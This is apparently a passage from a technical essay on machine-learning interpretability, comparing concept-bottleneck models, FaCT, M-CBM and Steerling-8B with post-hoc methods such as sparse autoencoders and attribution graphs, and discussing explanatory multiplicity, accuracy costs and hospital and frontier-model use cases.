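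Reconstruction matters more in FaCT than in a post-hoc explanation, because the classifier loses whatever the dictionary drops. On Gemma, the frozen decoder left 43% of the variance unexplained, compared with 15% for the fully trained version. FaCT loses at most three percentage points of accuracy, and might therefore lose more with a frozen dictionary. The soft-frozen version is a stronger baseline. When Korznikov and colleagues replaced Gemma's activations with reconstructions from this version, the model's predictions worsened about as little as with a fully trained autoencoder of the older ReLU type.

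TopK autoencoders did better than the other kinds on artificial data. When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the others almost none. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%. TopK had no such advantage on Gemma, where partly frozen versions again came close to the trained one. For images, Korznikov and colleagues compared by eye trained and untrained autoencoders on CLIP. Some trained features were clearer in two of the four layers, and many in the other two were ambiguous.

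FaCT's evaluations used single channels and random maps as baselines, so they can't answer the question. A direct test would train the three restricted versions on the same B-cos activations, insert each into the network and compare accuracy, C²-scores and user ratings over several seeds. If the soft-frozen version did as well, FaCT's concepts could still be recognisable and would still be the variables its logits come from, but the claim that the original B-cos network had learned them would lose most of its support.

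## Choosing between built-in and post-hoc explanations

The choice between built-in and post-hoc explanations depends largely on whether the goal is to replace a network or to explain an existing one, although advocates of built-in explanations have made more general claims. A developer who replaces an ordinary classifier with FaCT doesn't need FaCT's concepts to have existed in the original network, because FaCT computes its logits from them. But if an investigator wants to know why the original network mislabelled a photograph, the concepts in the explanation must have existed in that network.

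### The case for building explanations in

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts and hospitals should use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. She defines an explanation as a second model that imitates the opaque one. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original, so she concludes that every explanation must sometimes misrepresent the original. An explanation that agrees with the original in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and users can't tell which cases those are.

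A post-hoc model that imitates another model can also match its predictions while using different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that the fitted model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

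She also denies that a model must be less accurate to be interpretable. On data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences did about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Her general argument uses the Rashomon set, the set of all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. If the data allow many such models, at least one of them is probably interpretable.

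This argument works best for tables with meaningful columns. Images and text are harder, and many of the bottlenecks built for them lost several percentage points of accuracy. For images, Rudin points to ProtoPNet, whose explanations are, as she says, the model's actual computations. However, Hoffmann and colleagues later showed that patches ProtoPNet scores as similar may not look alike to a person. Her objection to imitations also doesn't apply to some post-hoc methods. For example, the exact split at a classifier's last layer uses the original network's own activations and weights, not an imitation of them. The concepts give an incomplete explanation, but the split reports what they don't cover as a residual.

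Guide Labs makes a broader argument. According to Madsen and colleagues, training a network only to predict does not push it to arrange its activations into units that people recognise, so post-hoc methods look for a structure that training never created. *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024) compares these methods to reading tea leaves. The essay, which the company's chief executive revised in March 2026, describes fifteen heat-map methods that still produce plausible pictures for a classifier whose last layer has random weights.

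Guide Labs sells models with built-in explanations, and its argument for them is weaker than the company claims. Training can produce a structure that the training objective doesn't require, and researchers can test whether it did. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) extracted concepts from ordinary image classifiers and built new classifiers around them. When explanations were equally short, the new classifiers were more accurate than ones built from concept lists written by a language model, so the extraction must have found something useful for the task.

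The argument also applies to most of Steerling-8B, because the transformer below its concept module is as opaque as any other. Madsen and colleagues accept this and claim a guarantee only for specified explanations. Adebayo lists some concepts the model learned without labels, including one for British spelling and one for broken Unicode. Someone had to identify these in the finished model, as with SAE entries.

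### The case for post-hoc methods

Post-hoc methods explain the network that made the decision. They also let researchers find concepts that nobody thought to list. De Santis and colleagues cite work in which researchers extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. Chess experts would probably not have listed those concepts beforehand. Researchers can also replace a poor dictionary by training another, without changing the network, whereas a developer who changes the concepts in a bottleneck has to retrain at least part of the classifier.

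The same freedom makes it easy to keep revising an explanation until it looks convincing. Rudin shows two heat maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. Researchers who publish only the map for the correct label would hide this problem. A post-hoc explanation is more credible if the researchers also explain a wrong answer, and if they decide before seeing the concepts which edits they will use to test it.

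Even careful post-hoc analysis can find a concept that the network represents but doesn't use. Ameisen and colleagues checked their attribution graphs by editing features in the original model, and any post-hoc explanation of a nonlinear network needs a similar check. Building concepts in avoids the problem only for computations that have to pass through those concepts. If the model has a large residual or side channel, the developer has to run the same checks.

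### Equally accurate networks with different explanations

Suppose that "yellow" and "stop arm", the folding sign on the side of a school bus, are either both present or both absent in every training photograph. Three linear label predictors then fit the data equally well:

| Label predictor | Contribution of "yellow" | Contribution of "stop arm" | Logit for a bus | Logit for a yellow lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
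| 2 × yellow | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 × stop arm | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| yellow + stop arm | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Each explanation describes its own network exactly. The explanations differ because the networks differ, although nobody could tell that from the training photographs. This is called explanatory multiplicity.

Madsen and colleagues argue against post-hoc methods because even a faithful explanation describes whichever network training happened to produce. They propose fixing the list of concepts, the rule for computing contributions and what counts as a concept being absent before training starts.

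Fixing the list of concepts makes explanations comparable. Explanations of two networks with the same list can both include a contribution for "yellow", whereas two separately trained dictionaries may not both have an entry for it. But a fixed list doesn't determine how much each concept counts, since all three predictors in the table have the same list. It also doesn't cover the concepts that Steerling-8B learns without labels, which could differ between training runs.

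In *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much bottleneck models with identical concept lists can differ. They trained groups of ten models and kept those close to a reference model, with a tolerance equivalent to about 1.5 percentage points in both task and concept accuracy. They then listed each model's ten most important concepts and counted the distinct concepts across the group, which would total 10 if the models agreed completely.

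Networks that differed only in their random seeds gave counts of 43 on animal photographs and 51 on birds. A second method, which penalised the networks for having similar concept activations, raised the counts to 59 and 63. Retraining with a different seed is therefore enough to change which concepts matter most, and the penalty increases the differences. For "beaver", the leading concepts in one network included "chewteeth" and "small", while those in another included "fly" and "stripes", which don't apply to beavers.

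Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a theorem about correlated input features. Suppose one network relies more on the first of two features, and an equally good network relies more on the second. A ranking that stays the same when the developer retrains and gets the other network is wrong about one of them, unless it ranks the features as tied. The three independent researchers checked their proof by computer, and its central step is the short argument above. That argument doesn't require the features to be inputs, so it should hold for correlated concepts too.

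Lasso keeps most weights at zero by penalising the sum of their absolute values. In their analysis, it gives all the importance to one of two correlated features. The absolute weights add up to 2 for each of the three predictors in the table, so this penalty doesn't favour any of them. De Santis and colleagues add a small penalty on squared weights, which would favour the third predictor because its squared weights add up to 2, compared with 4 for each of the others. The choice of penalty can therefore change the explanation even when the data give no reason to prefer one predictor.

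Averaging over several networks gives more stable explanations. Caraker and colleagues report that with at least 25 models, fewer than 1% of rankings flip. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) also reports that explanations agreed more after ensembling, but calls the problem open. An averaged explanation describes the group of networks, so it suits a system that decides by averaging the same networks, but it can't explain a decision that one of them made alone.

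Multiplicity also lets developers choose among networks of similar accuracy. On a face dataset, Feng and colleagues compared the fairness of ten such networks, measured as the difference between two groups in how often the network recognises a true case. The gap ranged from 0.001 to 0.059, so a developer could choose a fairer network with almost no loss of accuracy. They warn that having this choice encourages cherry-picking and suggest fixing the selection rule in advance.

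An investigator who asks why a particular network made a decision can ignore other equally good networks. Those networks matter to someone who wants to learn about buses or diseases from the explanation, because explaining one of them might lead to a different conclusion.

### Converting a network that already exists

Three approaches start from a trained network and add some properties of a built-in explanation. Each modifies the network, so its explanations describe the modified network rather than the original.

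B-cosification, which Arya, Rao and colleagues introduced in 2024, converts a conventional network to the B-cos design. It keeps the trained weights, replaces the layers with their B-cos counterparts and fine-tunes the result. The converted networks were about as interpretable as B-cos networks trained from scratch, were often more accurate and needed much less training. The method also worked on CLIP. Converted networks provide exact pixel contributions but no concepts, so a developer who wants them still has to insert a dictionary, as FaCT does.

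Another approach builds a bottleneck from the concepts that an SAE finds. DN-CBM, a 2024 method by Rao and colleagues, uses the SAE's activations on CLIP as the bottleneck. It names each concept after the text whose CLIP vector is closest to the concept's direction. Naming concepts this way takes almost no effort, but the method only works with CLIP.

De Santis and colleagues extend the idea to any image classifier with a method called M-CBM. They train an SAE on the classifier's activations and discard entries that are almost never active. GPT-4.1 then sees ten images that activate an entry and ten that don't, and proposes a name for the concept. Because the name is only a hypothesis, GPT-4.1 also marks the concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images. A new concept layer learns from these labels and serves as the bottleneck instead of the SAE's activations. A sparse linear predictor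 then computes the logits from this layer.

DN-CBM keeps the variables that the SAE found, even if their names are wrong. M-CBM instead trains new variables to fit the names, so the variables may no longer match what the SAE found in the original network.

To compare methods fairly, De Santis and colleagues limit the number of contributing concepts (NCC). This is the average number of concepts needed to make up 95% of the total absolute contribution to a class's logit. If the contributions have absolute values of 5, 3, 1.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first three make up 96% of the total, so the count is three. The table shows accuracy with an NCC of 5.

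| Images | Original network | M-CBM | Label-free bottleneck | DN-CBM | Concepts in M-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 76.7% | 73.7% | 58.1% | 48.1% | 278 |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 61.4% | 43.9% | 73 |
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% | 60.2% | 2,648 |

M-CBM loses between 3.0 and 6.6 points. DN-CBM's results partly reflect its use of CLIP, whereas the other two methods start from networks trained on the task. Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, which comes to roughly $12 for the skin lesions and $424 for ImageNet.

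De Santis and colleagues ask whether such a bottleneck can serve as an interpretable approximation of the original network. Accuracy isn't enough to answer this, because on ImageNet it implies only that the two models disagree on at least 4% of images. The share of images on which they agree would be a better measure.

The third approach, from *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), leaves the architecture alone and makes the network respond to corrections. It needs a small set of images with concept labels, from which a probe learns to read the concepts off an activation vector z. When a user corrects a concept, the method looks for a nearby vector z′ that satisfies the probe by minimising

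distance between z and z′ + λ × concept loss of the probe at z′

The layers above then run on z′. The change may not affect an ordinary network's output, because the probe can read information that those layers don't use. Fine-tuning the network to predict well after corrections addresses this. On chest X-rays, the fine-tuned networks responded better to corrections than concept bottlenecks did, but they still don't divide a logit into contributions.

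### Five questions, in order

1. Can the developer change or retrain the network? If not, only post-hoc methods remain. Someone who can't even read the activations can only edit the input and compare the outputs.

2. Must the explanation be of this network, or would any good network do? An investigation of a past decision has to examine the network that made it, even if a more interpretable replacement is available. For future decisions, the developer can switch to a network with built-in explanations.

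3. Is the vocabulary known? If experts already reason with a short list of concepts, a bottleneck can use it. Otherwise the developer can extract concepts from a trained network. Lists written by a language model need checking. For skin lesions, De Santis and colleagues found that they included "warm to the touch" and "medical report".

4. Is an exact sum enough, or must the scores predict the effects of edits? A linear path from the concepts to the logit provides both. In FaCT the sum is exact, but the developer has to measure the effects. If users will correct concepts, the developer should test the corrections they are likely to make, including partial ones.

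5. How much accuracy can the application give up? Rudin proposes that organisations introducing an opaque model should have to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Developers can do this without a legal requirement, and the result replaces a general belief about the trade-off with a measured difference.

Leakage can make that difference in accuracy look too small. De Santis and colleagues retested Srivastava and colleagues' VLG-CBM on the bird photographs. With one or two concepts per prediction, it was nearly as accurate as the original network, even after random words replaced the concept names. VLG-CBM checks for each concept only in images of the classes assigned to that concept, so its concept layer can learn to recognise the classes instead of the concepts. When the researchers labelled every concept across all images, accuracy with an NCC of 5 was 69.1%, compared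 with 76.7% for the original network. Developers should therefore repeat the accuracy test with random concept names before accepting that the loss is small.

### A hospital X-ray classifier

Rudin describes a medical network that had learned to use the word "portable" in X-ray images. The word identifies the type of machine. Hospitals often use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the word can help predict disease even though it shows nothing about the patient's anatomy.

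Suppose a hospital suspects this fault in a classifier it already uses. The answer to the second question is then "this network", so the hospital needs a post-hoc method. If the supplier provides the activations, an engineer can extract concepts from the last layer and check whether one of them responds to the printed word. If only the outputs are available, the engineer can paint over the word to match the background and run the classifier again. A large change in the logit would support the suspicion if painting over a similar area elsewhere changes it only slightly.

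Replacing the classifier with a concept bottleneck might not remove the fault. A list of medical findings has no entry for "portable", but the encoder could still use the word to predict one of the findings, and the explanation would then attribute the diagnosis to that finding. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that all such models have this weakness, because the step from image to concept remains opaque. The hospital should run the same painting test on the concept activations.

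A hospital commissioning a new classifier has more choice. For knee arthritis, radiologists already have a vocabulary of concepts, and Koh and colleagues' bottleneck model performed as well as the standard network. A linear label predictor would make the effect of each correction predictable, but corrections may improve it less. If the radiologists mainly want to correct the classifier and don't need to know each concept's exact contribution to the output, fine-tuning an ordinary network to respond to corrections may work better.

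If the vocabulary is incomplete, the hospital could build the bottleneck from extracted concepts. In one example, M-CBM wrongly diagnosed basal cell carcinoma because it detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting this concept to zero corrected the diagnosis. But M-CBM also linked ordinary moles to terms for skin tone. De Santis and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 misread images in which they had highlighted the skin around the mole. A dermatologist would have to catch such errors. The loss of 6.6 points on skin lesions may also be too large for a diagnostic tool.

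### A deployed frontier language model

A company that can use a frontier model only through its public interface can change the prompt and compare the answers, but it can't read the activations, so it can't extract concepts from them. The model's developer can read every activation. However, training a new model with built-in concepts wouldn't explain what the deployed one did. No complete vocabulary of concepts exists, and splitting the final logits into concepts would miss most of the computation. The developer therefore has to use post-hoc tools on the earlier layers and confirm their results with edits.

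Developers have published work of this kind. OpenAI trained SAEs on GPT-4, and Anthropic built attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Adebayo criticizes SAEs but describes them as the dominant technique for studying models' internal mechanisms.

The developer could consider building concepts into its next model. Steerling-8B is the largest example here, but its scaling results don't show how much capability a model of 8 billion parameters loses when concepts are built in. Madsen and colleagues estimate that the same concept module would take up less than 1% of a frontier model's parameters, which is a small addition to memory, but the estimate doesn't measure any loss of capability. Adebayo reports that suppressing selected concepts reduced Steerling-8B's harmful outputs from 80% to 29%, a larger reduction than fine-tuning on 10,000 labelled examples achieved. This company figure is evidence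 that the concepts help control the model, but it doesn't show that they explain its ordinary answers.

OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) provides separate evidence on how built-in structure affects a model's capability. The researchers forced most of a language model's weights to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For simple tasks, they could then isolate small circuits whose parts often matched recognisable concepts. Making the weights sparser made the circuits easier to understand but the model less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Frontier models are far larger, so a developer can't yet assume that this approach would work for them.

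### Options, guarantees and costs

The accuracy losses below come from different datasets and starting networks, so they indicate the size of each cost but don't rank the methods.

| Option | Network it explains | What holds by construction | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc concepts at the last layer | The original | Exact sum with a residual | Says little about earlier layers |
| Attribution graph | The original, for one prompt | Exact sum with error terms, while attention stays frozen | Training transcoders, sorting hundreds of nodes, testing edits |
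| Fine-tuning for corrections | A fine-tuned version | No exact sum over concepts | Some concept labels and fine-tuning |
| B-cosification | A converted version | Pixel contributions add up, apart from any positional embeddings | Fine-tuning; no concepts |
| FaCT | A B-cos network with a dictionary inserted | Exact sum over concepts | Up to 3 points on ImageNet relative to the B-cos network |
| M-CBM | A new bottleneck on the original's frozen layers | Exact sum and predictable edits from the concept layer onward | 3.0 to 6.6 points with an NCC of 5; about $0.16 per concept |
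| Bottleneck with expert concepts and a linear predictor | A new network | Exact sum and predictable edits from the concept layer onward | Concept labels; 2.4 to 6.8 points on birds |
| Concept module in a language model | A new language model | Exact sum with a residual | Labelling the training text and training from scratch; unknown loss of capability at 8 billion parameters |
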